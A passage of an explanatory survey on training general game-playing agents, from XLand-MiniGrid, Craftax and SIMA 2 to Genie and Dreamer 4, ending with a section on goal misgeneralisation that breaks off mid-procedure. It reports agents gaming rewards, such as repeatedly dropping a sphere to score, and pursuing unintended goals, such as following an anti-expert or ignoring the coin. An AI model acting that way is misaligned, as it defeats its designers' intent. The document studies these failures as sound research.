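XLand-MiniGrid is fast because it runs the simulator and the training on the same chip, with thousands of worlds in parallel. Usually a simulator runs on an ordinary processor and sends its observations to the chip that trains the network, which slows training. On one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, XLand-MiniGrid reaches about a million timesteps a second during training.

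This design also limits what the worlds can contain. When parallel worlds need different branches of the program, the chip computes every branch for all of them and discards the unused results. Choosing a new room layout at every reset would mean generating all the layouts each time, so the layouts are fixed in advance and mostly only the doors and objects move. Varied terrain like XLand's is among the things this method handles worst.

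### What the baseline agents learned

Like AdA, the baseline agent adapts through its memory while its weights stay fixed, but it uses an ordinary recurrent network and was trained without a teacher or a curriculum. Nikulin and colleagues trained it for 10 billion timesteps on each benchmark, which took three to five hours on one A100, and tested it on 4,096 tasks with 25 trials each. Its scores were far below the best possible, especially at the 20th percentile.

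On the hardest benchmark, they then trained it for a trillion timesteps, ten times as many as AdA had. The run took three days on eight A100s and didn't improve the agent much. DeepMind's comparisons in XLand 2.0 suggest a reason, since ordinary recurrent networks failed to adapt there and agents trained without a curriculum did much worse. Plentiful experience evidently doesn't make up for a weak training method, though this run can't show which missing part mattered most.

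In a separate test of generalisation, the agent trained on only three types of goal: holding an object, standing next to one, and putting two objects next to each other. It was then tested on types it had not seen in training, such as putting one object directly above another. Training and test scores differed greatly on every benchmark, even the trivial one.

Some of the new goals are stricter versions of familiar ones. For example, instead of accepting any of the four ways to place two objects next to each other, a new goal may require the first to be directly above the second. An agent that kept rearranging the right pair would soon succeed. But in training, an unrewarded placement always meant that the agent had the wrong pair or the wrong kind of goal, so it had no reason to learn to try the same pair in a different arrangement.

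### A dataset of agents learning

*XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of agents recorded in the grid as they learned. It covers 28,876 tasks from the medium benchmark and about 113 billion timesteps. For each task, an agent trained for a billion timesteps across 8,192 parallel worlds, and the team kept the records of 32 of those worlds, or one timestep in 256. Collecting the data took 50,000 GPU-hours, about as many chip-hours as AdA and its teacher needed, even though the simulator is fast.

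The records are meant for Algorithm Distillation, a method that trains a Transformer to predict the next action in another agent's learning history. A Transformer that learns to do this should improve its own play from one attempt to the next on a new task.

The network improved only a little. Its average score on 1,024 new tasks from the trivial benchmark rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 attempts, while the agents whose histories it had learned from finished at 0.915 on average. Results with the main dataset were similar, though the network improved faster. It also struggled with tasks from its own training data when they involved several rules. A second method, which learns to predict the best action directly, failed even on the trivial tasks, which Nikulin and colleagues attribute to its inability to cope with a partial view of the world.

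Some of the weakness may come from the data. On the hardest tasks, an agent starting from scratch might never find any reward, so the team first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the rules visible, then hid the rules and continued training it on each task separately. Many of the histories therefore begin with an agent that already scores well, and contain less of the early trial and error that the Transformer is supposed to learn from. The team acknowledges that this could hurt performance. All the histories also come from single-room worlds.

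### Avalon, Craftax and Kinetix

Avalon keeps the 3D world, the physics and the first-person view but drops XLand's variety of goals. Every task is to find food and survive, and the generator changes the world so that reaching the food takes a particular skill, for example by putting fruit on a cliff or across a chasm. Avalon has 16 basic tasks and four that combine them. The agent controls a head and two hands, much as a person does with a virtual-reality headset. For comparison, Albrecht and colleagues recorded 32 people playing the 1,000 test worlds.

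On a scale where random play scores 0 and the average person scores 1, the best agent scored 0.27 on the basic tasks and 0.04 on the combined ones. Ten times as much training raised its overall score only from 0.20 to 0.23. Agents trained only on the basic tasks did at least as well on the combined ones as agents trained on all 20 tasks. Training on many tasks together did help agents partly master climbing, descending and avoiding predators, which they could not learn when they trained on those tasks alone.

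Some of the scores overstate what the agents understood. For instance, they learned to open doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, which works reliably but isn't how the latch is meant to be used.

Craftax is a survival game on a grid, seen from above. To make it, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) first rewrote an existing game, Crafter, to run about 250 times faster. A standard algorithm then reached 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes on one GPU. Much of Crafter's difficulty had evidently come from its limit of a million timesteps, so the team built a harder game with nine floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements.

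Craftax has no goal language, so researchers can't generate new tasks for it as they can in XLand-MiniGrid. But one mechanic, its coloured potions, is close to XLand 2.0's hidden rules. The potions' effects change at random from game to game, and the player has to drink them to find out which ones help. Matthews and colleagues report that neither methods that reward exploration nor those that choose training levels by regret made material progress on the game.

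Unlike XLand-MiniGrid, *Kinetix* (2024) keeps XLand's combination of physics and generated tasks, but in two dimensions instead of three. It is designed to train general agents on a wide range of physical control problems.

### How long 100 billion timesteps take

The table converts the reported speeds into the time needed for 100 billion timesteps, the length of AdA's training.

| Environment | Hardware | Timesteps per second | Time for 100 billion |
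|---|---|---|---|
| XLand, 2021 agents | 8 TPUv3 chips | 50,000 | 23 days |
| XLand 2.0, AdA | 64 TPUv3 chips | about 41,000 | 28 days |
| XLand-MiniGrid | 1 A100 | about 1 million | 28 hours |
| XLand-MiniGrid | 8 A100s | 3.85 million | 7 hours |
| XLand-MiniGrid with images | 1 GPU | 20,000 | 58 days |
| Craftax | 1 RTX 4090 | about 280,000 | 4 days |
| Avalon, simulation only | 1 GPU | 7,000 | 165 days |

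A run in XLand-MiniGrid on one A100 uses about 1,500 times fewer chip-hours than AdA's run. But the A100 is newer than the chips AdA used, and XLand-MiniGrid's baseline network is far smaller than AdA's. The figure of a million timesteps a second also comes from the smallest grid and the trivial benchmark. At the speed of the main experiments, 100 billion timesteps would take 30 to 50 hours.

The row for images shows that most of the saving comes from giving the agent numbers instead of pictures. When Nikulin and colleagues gave it pictures of the grid, the simulator still ran at millions of timesteps a second, but the pictures and the larger network took up so much memory that only 1,024 worlds fitted on the chip instead of 16,384. Training slowed to about 20,000 timesteps a second. It may have been even slower, because they also report that 250 million timesteps took eight hours, or fewer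 than 9,000 a second. Their pictures have seven times as many pixels as XLand's, so smaller ones would help, but removing the physics would still not have made training cheap if the agent had to learn from pictures.

### What a flat grid leaves out

When DeepMind released Lab2D, a tool for building 2D environments, its researchers wrote that these simpler worlds can often capture the relevant complexity of a problem, as Computing's *DeepMind open-sources Lab2D to support creation of 2D environments for AI* reported. This is a good argument for using 2D worlds to study hidden rules, because the choice between two pairs of objects, one of which ruins the task, is the same on a grid as in a 3D world.

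XLand-MiniGrid is less useful for studying the behaviour that drew attention to XLand in 2021. On a grid, an agent can't throw a slab against a ledge and walk up it, or earn points by repeatedly dropping a sphere. There are also no co-players, so researchers can't use it to study whether agents learn to cooperate or to keep out of each other's way. Each goal is a single condition, so agents don't have to choose between different options.

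Replacing images with code numbers makes objects trivial to identify, but it can make generalisation harder. An agent trained on images may recognise something useful in a new shape because it resembles shapes the agent has seen before. A new code number has no such resemblance to the old ones, and the network has usually learned nothing about it.

Lack of varied terrain may matter even for research on adaptation. When DeepMind trained agents in an empty room, larger networks soon stopped helping, and the same could happen with XLand-100B, whose histories take place in single rooms. But the agents in the empty room had also learned from different teachers than those on varied terrain, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the terrain.

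The XLand finding that has held up best in other environments is that agents need training tasks suited to their ability. Agents performed much worse in XLand when the task filter was removed, and in Avalon the agent that trained without a curriculum for 50 million timesteps did no better than random play. On XLand-MiniGrid, Rutherford and colleagues got better agents by selecting levels for learnability than by sampling at random. The ranking of methods for choosing tasks has been less consistent. Level replay was the best of three options in XLand 2.0 but worked less well than selecting for learnability on XLand-MiniGrid, and choosing levels by regret achieved little in Craftax.

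There is less evidence about adaptation. Agents on the grid improve from trial to trial, but none of these papers trains the same agent on matching 2D and 3D tasks. The baseline's poor scores could be due to its simple design, the hidden goals or the grid itself. Training a grid version of AdA, with attention, a teacher and level replay, would help distinguish between these explanations, and XLand-MiniGrid is fast enough that a university laboratory could probably do it.

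## Agents in commercial games and generated worlds

While other researchers made XLand simpler and cheaper to run, Google DeepMind moved its agents into richer worlds. Some of these are commercial video games, and others are generated by neural networks called world models. AdA learned everything it knew inside XLand 2.0, but the newer agents start from a model already trained on text and images from the internet, so they can recognise a campfire before they have played any game.

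### An agent built on a language model

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first of these agents, SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), in March 2024. SIMA follows instructions in ordinary language across many 3D games. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its successor, SIMA learned more than 600 skills, such as turning left, climbing a ladder and opening a map. It couldn't produce text, and it had learned language only from annotated recordings of play, which limited its vocabulary.

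*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a technical paper from December 2025, describes how the new agent works. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast but less capable member of Google's Gemini family, trained further on games. It receives the picture a human player would see, with about 130 times as many pixels as an XLand agent's view, and has no access to the game's internal data. It responds in text with a fixed format, which a program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements.

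Most of the training data comes from people playing. In some sessions, one person watched the screen and gave instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the actions it describes. In others, people played freely and described their actions afterwards. This gave more varied play, but the descriptions may not match the player's intent. Recordings don't contain a player's reasoning, so the team had Gemini Pro, a larger model, write reasoning and dialogue for a small number of recordings. The team also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's other abilities.

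The last stage of training is reinforcement learning on tasks that each consist of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checks for success. The SIMA Team kept the tasks that a person could finish within a time limit, whereas XLand's 2021 filter chose tasks by what the agent could do. The training worlds are three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3.

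SIMA 2 learns from human examples, which XLand aimed to avoid, but it can follow instructions that nobody wrote into its training tasks. XLand agents could only receive goals built from 212 predicates. When a user asked SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned in text that this meant the red house and walked there. It also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game data was in English.

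### SIMA 2's scores

SIMA 2 completed an average of 65% of test tasks in the environments it trained on (SiliconANGLE, 2025), compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. Time limits partly explain why people were only slightly ahead. Some tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and players often ran out of time because of network delays, inattention at the start or awkward controls. They did better without the limits. SIMA 2 came closest to human performance at using and moving objects. It was weaker at gathering resources and at combat, such as hunting a deer in Valheim, which requires creeping up from downwind, striking quickly and chasing the deer if it escapes.

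Agents are harder to score in commercial games than in XLand because commercial games rarely let another program read their internal state. The team could check the exact state only in its research environments and in a research version of Minecraft. In the other games, either a program looked for text on the screen, such as a message that the player had picked up an item, or five people rated a video of each attempt. For some tasks, the text had to stay on the screen for several seconds so that an agent did not get credit for opening the right menu by accident and moving on.

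The team tested generalisation on two games kept out of training: ASKA, a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024, and Minecraft. The Minecraft test used 50 tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 random starting configurations. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than ten percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, the first SIMA succeeded at only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 had some success on 26 of the 50 tasks.

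On their first attempts, people who had never played these games succeeded at about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching this level. The comparison applies only to first attempts, because people learned the basics within two or three tasks. AdA was designed for that kind of quick learning, but SIMA 2 has only a short memory of recent play, and it improved in a new game through further training.

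Minecraft was also held out in a weaker sense than XLand's test tasks, because Gemini had learned about the game from the internet before SIMA 2's game training began. The team intended the Minecraft test to measure how well the agent uses that knowledge, which the human beginners lacked. ASKA is a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game because it is so recent, although Gemini may still have seen something about it.

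The Gemini models' knowledge of games was not enough for them to play well. Without SIMA 2's game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments and Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts. These figures are for models from 2025, and Google has since released Gemini 4. Game training also made SIMA 2 worse than the original model at other tasks. It scored 8% lower on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science questions. The paper calls these losses minor, which understates the drops in mathematics and science.

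Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, found the result interesting and noted that earlier attempts to train one system on several games had failed. "Playing in real time from visual input only is 'hard mode,'" he said, as quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. The scores come from Google DeepMind's own tests, and at launch the company gave access only to a small group of academics and game developers.

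### Letting a model set tasks and give rewards

XLand's generator could invent a goal and check it because DeepMind had written both the goal language and the simulator. Nobody has written either for most commercial games. To let SIMA 2 practise in a new game without human help, the team used Gemini models for both jobs, in a repeating cycle:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, receives the current scene and produces an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
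2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The program stores the attempt with its score, and the team trains the next version of SIMA 2 on the stored attempts.

The task setter can also receive the agent's earlier scores, which makes the cycle an automatic curriculum without XLand's numerical thresholds. For example, SIMA 2 struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, and the task setter gave it practice until it could use the menu. The team calibrated the reward model by adjusting its prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

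The team first ran the cycle in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task and averaged higher than people with hours of experience in the game. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agent practised the same tasks it was tested on, and the Gemini-based reward model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores.

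A second experiment is more convincing. The team ran the full cycle, with the task setter choosing the tasks. A person then told the resulting agent to advance through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must build. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game's own code determines whether a shelter exists, so this result does not depend on Gemini's judgement.

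### How a neural network generates a playable world

An ordinary game stores a state, such as a list of objects and their positions. Its code updates the state after each action and draws a picture from it. Genie instead predicts each picture from the earlier pictures and the player's actions, without such a list.

Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, describe the process. An encoder compresses each frame of video into a smaller set of numbers, $z_t$. A Transformer trained on a large collection of videos predicts the next set from the past ones and the actions $a$:

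$$z_{t+1}\sim p_\theta\big(z_{t+1}\mid z_1,\dots,z_t,\ a_1,\dots,a_t\big).$$

A decoder turns $z_{t+1}$ into a picture, the player responds to it with another action, and the cycle repeats.

Genie 2 makes each prediction by diffusion, which starts with random noise and gradually removes it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set out a standard version. In training, the program blends a real frame $x_1$ with noise $x_0$,

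$$x_\tau=(1-\tau)\,x_0+\tau\,x_1,$$

and the network $f_\theta$ learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real frame, $x_1-x_0$. To generate a new frame, the program starts from pure noise at $\tau=0$ and takes small steps in the predicted direction until $\tau=1$:

$$x_{\tau+d}=x_\tau+f_\theta(x_\tau,\tau)\,d.$$

A typical diffusion model needs 64 or more steps per frame, which is too slow for play. Newer methods need as few as four.

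In a world like this, a tree the player has turned away from exists only in the record of earlier frames. If the record is too short, or the network makes poor use of it, the player may turn back and find a different tree. Errors also accumulate, because each frame becomes part of the input for the next.

### Genie 2, 3 and 4

Genie 1 generated 2D worlds. Its successors generate 3D ones, and each has kept its worlds consistent for longer:

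| | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 4, 2024 | August 5, 2025 | October 27, 2026 |
| Real-time play | Only at reduced quality | Yes, at 24 frames a second | Yes |
| Length of play | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | A few minutes | A few minutes |
| Consistency | Up to a minute | Visual memory of up to a minute | Up to two minutes |

Genie 2 builds a world from a single image. In one demonstration, the first SIMA agent faced two houses in a forest and opened the red door or the blue door as instructed. The published outtakes show obvious mistakes by the model, such as a ghost appearing in a garden while the player does nothing. In speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, the team says the worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds.

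Genie 3 can generate a world from a text description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, show trees beside a building that stay the same as they go in and out of view. This consistency emerged from training, without an explicit 3D model of the scene. They also report that the agent can perform few actions, that interactions between independent agents are unreliable, and that real places are not reproduced with geographic accuracy. Hafner and colleagues describe the controls as camera movements and one general "interact" button, which are too limited for XLand's games of carrying, dropping and freezing objects. A user can change the weather or add an object by typing a request, but the agent does not usually make such changes itself. The physics can also fail. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) gives the example of people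 who appear to walk backward, and warns that an agent trained in an unreliable world may not perform correctly in the real one.

Genie 4 adds sound, speech and more realistic human movement. It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Two minutes is also the length of one XLand game from 2021, but AdA's longest episodes lasted more than half an hour. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says that objects and visual details can still drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated edits or when the player moves around. Interactions between several agents remain a research problem, as they were for Genie 3.

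Other Gemini models now help run the simulation. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks an event into steps and checks whether each one has happened. In a robotics demonstration, a Gemini model writes a plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. This makes complicated events more reliable, but it creates a problem for testing agents. If a caption describes the robot picking up a cup, Genie 4 may show a successful grasp whatever the robot's controls did. Genie 3 avoided this problem in its tests with SIMA because it received only the agent's actions, not the agent's goal.

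SIMA 2 has already trained in Genie 3. The SIMA Team generated photorealistic city scenes for training and natural landscapes for testing, then ran the self-improvement cycle on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom. This is a better test of generalisation than the fixed list in ASKA, because the agent had not practised in natural landscapes. But Gemini again did the scoring, and nearly all the tasks were about navigation, which requires little physics simulation.

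### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4, built by Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, learns inside a model of a single game, Minecraft. An earlier version learned by playing the real game, and all the Minecraft agents in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) found diamonds within 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 had to learn to find them from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practicing in the game. A robot might face the same restriction, since letting a partly trained robot experiment can be dangerous.

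Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict the recorded video from past frames and the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Next, the team adds a policy that imitates the players and a reward model that predicts whether they have completed one of 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. Finally, the team trains the policy inside the world model. Each run starts from a recorded moment, the world model generates what follows, and the reward model supplies the rewards. A penalty for moving too far from the original human-like policy keeps the agent's behaviour reasonable.

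The team tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long sessions of real Minecraft, using a fixed sequence of prompts to lead it from one item to the next. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of sessions, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. VPT, an OpenAI agent that learned from about 100 times as much recorded play, rarely got past making sticks. Dreamer 4 did better with practice in the world model than with imitation alone, especially on the harder items.

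This result is stronger evidence for learning in a generated world than SIMA 2's results in Genie 3, because the final test used the real game. If the world model or the reward model had been badly wrong, the agent would have learned habits that failed in Minecraft.

The researchers also tested Dreamer 4's world model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, including building a wall and riding a boat. In Oasis, the best competing model, the player completed five, and once the player had placed a few blocks, the model tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still has clear weaknesses. It uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

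With the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings, the model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with the actions for every hour. A future model could therefore learn mostly from ordinary internet video, which rarely records which keys or buttons were pressed. Such a model might eventually combine Genie's variety with Dreamer 4's accuracy, but Hafner and colleagues have not yet trained one.

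### Coded and generated worlds compared

| | XLand | Commercial games | Genie's worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Vast numbers of games from a small stock of parts | A few games, each with rich content | Nearly any scene a user can describe |
| Physics | Fixed by code | Fixed by code | Learned from video, sometimes wrong |
| State | Fully known | Usually hidden from researchers | No stored list of objects |
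| Reward | Computed from the state | On-screen text, human raters or a model | A model's judgement of a video |
| Repeatability | Exact starting state | Saved games | Same opening, but the rest can differ |
| Main cost | Writing the simulator | Licences and human recordings | Computing every frame |

Genie's worlds are more varied than XLand's mainly in how they look. A stained-glass valley and a crowded railway station look almost nothing alike, but an agent with Genie 3's controls mostly walks to a target in both. XLand's worlds all look similar, but they can require an agent to hide, build a ramp or work out which two objects combine to make a third.

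Repeatability matters most for research on adaptation. In "Wrong pair disappears", AdA could learn from its first mistake because the same pair of objects did the same thing in every trial. A world model would have to apply an invented rule correctly each time, even after the relevant frames had left its memory. Restarting from the same image doesn't restore the whole world, because the model hasn't generated what is behind the player. Reusing the same random noise would reproduce a session exactly if the agent repeated its actions, but an agent that has learned something will act differently.

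Generated worlds also take a lot of computing power to run. Dreamer 4's world model produces 21 frames a second on one H100, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip. The 2021 XLand system processed about 6,250 timesteps a second on each of its much older chips, and that included training the agent. At 21 frames a second, AdA's 100 billion timesteps would take a single H100 about 150 years. Generating many worlds in parallel would use the chip more efficiently, so the actual gap is smaller. But Hafner and colleagues point out that models like Genie often need many chips for a single scene.

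### When a model replaces the predicate

XLand's simulator can determine whether a purple sphere is near a black pyramid even when both are behind the agent. A model that scores a video has to estimate the distance from the images, and it can't check anything the camera missed. In SIMA 2's training cycle, the scoring model also gives one score for the whole attempt instead of a reward at each timestep, so the agent gets less information about which moment earned the score. In a generated world, there may be no correct answer about whether the agent succeeded. If a target mushroom turns into a rock while the agent is looking away, nothing in the simulator records whether the agent reached the mushroom.

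Mistakes by the judge do the most damage on tasks that the agent can rarely do. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and that the judge accepts 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. The share of accepted attempts that are really failures is

$$\frac{0.98\times0.05}{0.98\times0.05+0.02\times0.90}\approx 73\%.$$

Nearly three-quarters of the examples marked as successes would therefore teach the agent the wrong thing. If the agent succeeded half the time, only about 5% of the examples the same judge marked as successes would be false. This is a good reason for the task setter to choose tasks the agent can probably complete, and for researchers to check a sample of accepted attempts by hand.

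Without predicates, designers also can't analyse a game before anyone plays it. XLand's team could calculate a game's competitiveness in advance, and a program could prove that two differently worded goals were the same. Nobody can do either reliably for a goal like "gather the berries". Giving up predicates is still worthwhile for many purposes, because people can state most of what they want in words but very little of it in XLand's four relations.

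Google DeepMind's next large research environment is again a coded world rather than a generated one. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a partnership with the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003. The research starts in an offline copy of the game. It is meant to develop agents that remember what they learn, plan over weeks or even years, and deal with large numbers of other agents. The first two goals are difficult because SIMA 2 has a short memory and trouble with long tasks, and a Genie world that lasts a few minutes is too short to test them.

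## Testing which goal an agent has learned

A coded world like XLand can compute an exact reward, but that reward doesn't determine which goal an agent learns. Suppose an agent earns reward for being near the purple sphere, and in every training game another player stands beside the sphere. The agent could learn to go to the sphere or to go to the player. Both earn the same score in training, and they lead to different behavior only when the sphere and the player are in different places.

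If the agent then walks skilfully to the player and stays there, it shows goal misgeneralisation. It trained with correct rewards and kept its skills in a new situation, but it pursues an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added more, including one in a 3D world much like XLand.

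### Wrong goal, lost skill or wrong reward

A low score on a new task often means only that the agent has lost its skill. When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that misgeneralises its goal still navigates and avoids obstacles, so it can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

A wrongly specified reward lets an agent score well without doing what its designers wanted. The XLand agent that kept dropping the sphere in "Stop Rolling" earned its points within the rules of a faulty formula. An agent with a misgeneralised goal, by contrast, scores badly even though the formula matches what its designers wanted.

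Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction between wrong goals and lost skills into a calculation. Write $\tau$ for the record of what an agent did, and compare

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum is the probability of that record if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$. The second is the probability of the same record if the agent is following some fixed rule $d$ with no goal behind it. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. An agent misgeneralises its goal if the first sum is larger and its reward is low. In a small grid maze, the method calculated a 99.99% chance of being goal-directed for a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and about 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is intractable in large worlds,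 so in practice researchers judge by watching what the agent does.

In both papers, an agent has a goal if its behaviour fits that goal, even if its network doesn't explicitly represent it. An agent can therefore misgeneralise without being a mesa-optimiser.

### Why training reward can't separate the two

Let $g$ be the intended goal and $g'$ the accidental one. If they pay the same in every state that the agent visits in training, then

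$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_g(s_t)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_{g'}(s_t)$$

for every training game. The algorithm computes the same updates to the weights whichever goal the designers had in mind, and more training of the same kind doesn't help. What the agent learns then depends on which features the network and the algorithm pick up most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler to recognise or that pay off more often.

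It is hard to predict which features those will be. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. Crosses were the most attractive shape and black was the least attractive colour.

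Training had not dictated the agents' choices, but a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Most of the agents had trained on one object and then on another, and they still somewhat favoured features of the first. An agent's latest training task therefore does not fully reveal its goal. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, so the preference for shape may not carry over to other designs.

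### Following an anti-expert

The 3D example comes from DeepMind's research on cultural transmission, the passing of knowledge from one individual to another. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, built a world of bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres, and divided each task into a world, a game and co-players as XLand does. The player has to visit the spheres in a repeating order that it isn't told. It gets 1 point for the first sphere it enters and 1 for each correct sphere after that, and loses 1 for each incorrect one. The order works in both directions, so with $n$ spheres a random guess is right with probability

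$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!},$$

or one in twelve for five spheres.

In training, a scripted expert that knew the order often shared the world with the agent. The expert disappeared and reappeared during the game, so the agent had to remember the route as well as follow it. The agent received no direct reward for following the expert, but the designers encouraged it to notice the expert by training its network to predict where the expert was.

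An automatic curriculum adjusted the size and bumpiness of the world, the obstacles, and the expert's speed and reliability. It was guided by how much the agent gained from the expert:

$$\text{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score, and the $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half only. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0, one that only follows gets about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers gets about 1. The curriculum made tasks harder when this number rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75.

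The training worked very well by its own standard. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown it.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an anti-expert, which always goes to a wrong sphere next. They used worlds 32 metres across with obstacles and five spheres, ran 100 random seeds for each type of partner, and kept the partner present throughout. The agent followed the anti-expert around the course and did far worse than a random policy. Following an anti-expert through ten spheres earns 1 point and loses 9, a net score of −8, while standing still loses no points. The agent observed its rewards, so it had evidence of its mistake from the second sphere on and should have stopped following and tried other orders.

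Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen a version of this when their agent kept repeating a wrong route alone after the bot that demonstrated it vanished. They call this unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, and suggest training with a mixture of good and bad ones.

This is a better example than most because nobody designed the training to produce it. But the goal may not be the only thing that went wrong. Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, or at least able to learn it quickly. This agent could navigate, but it couldn't solve the task without a bot to show it the order, and they don't report whether a little extra training would have fixed that. Part of the failure may have been that the agent couldn't find the order by experiment. That doesn't explain why it kept following a bot while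 it was losing reward, since it could have stopped without knowing the order.

The curriculum may have contributed. In a simpler version with flat ground and no curriculum, the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember, and finally to work out the order by trying spheres itself, at which point its gain from the expert fell back towards zero. The researchers used the curriculum to prevent that last stage because they wanted an agent that learns from others. It would be worth testing whether the independent version ignores an anti-expert.

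### Moving the coin

CoinRun, a platform game from OpenAI's early work on generalisation, gives the clearest result. In the normal game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this version and then put the coin in random places. The agents ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before.

The agent's behaviour fits the goal of going right, but it also fits the goal of reaching the wall at the end of the level. To separate the two, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent kept going through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The value function's estimates, however, were highest just before the wall and barely depended on whether a coin was there. Apparently, the agent's policy had learned the goal of going right and its value function had learned the goal of reaching the wall, both of which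 were wrong.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and saw the same failure. Their agent scored nearly as well when the coin was invisible, so it had collected most of its coins by accident. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

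Experiments like these are easy when a program builds the levels, because the tester can move the coin, hide it or open the wall without changing anything else. The tester also wrote the reward, and so knows what the agent was supposed to do. A recording of an agent playing an ordinary commercial game might never be enough to tell whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to go right.

### A worked test in XLand

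XLand's predicates allow a more precise version of the same experiment. What follows is a design, not a published result. The intended goal and the accidental one are

$$g=\text{near(me, purple sphere)},\qquad g'=\text{near(me, opponent)}.$$

The two predicates have four combinations, and training should include only the first two rows of the table:

| Near the sphere | Near the player | Reward | Where it occurs |
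|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | Training and test |
| no | no | 0 | Training and test |
| yes | no | 1 | Test only |
| no | yes | 0 | Test only |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the agent in varied worlds with a co-player that never moves and a purple sphere on level floor at its feet. "Near" means within a metre, so the two predicates will sometimes disagree at the edges. The simulator can count those timesteps, and the tester can discard games with too many of them.
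2. Test the agent in new worlds with the sphere and the player still together. A drop in score here means that the agent has lost some skill.
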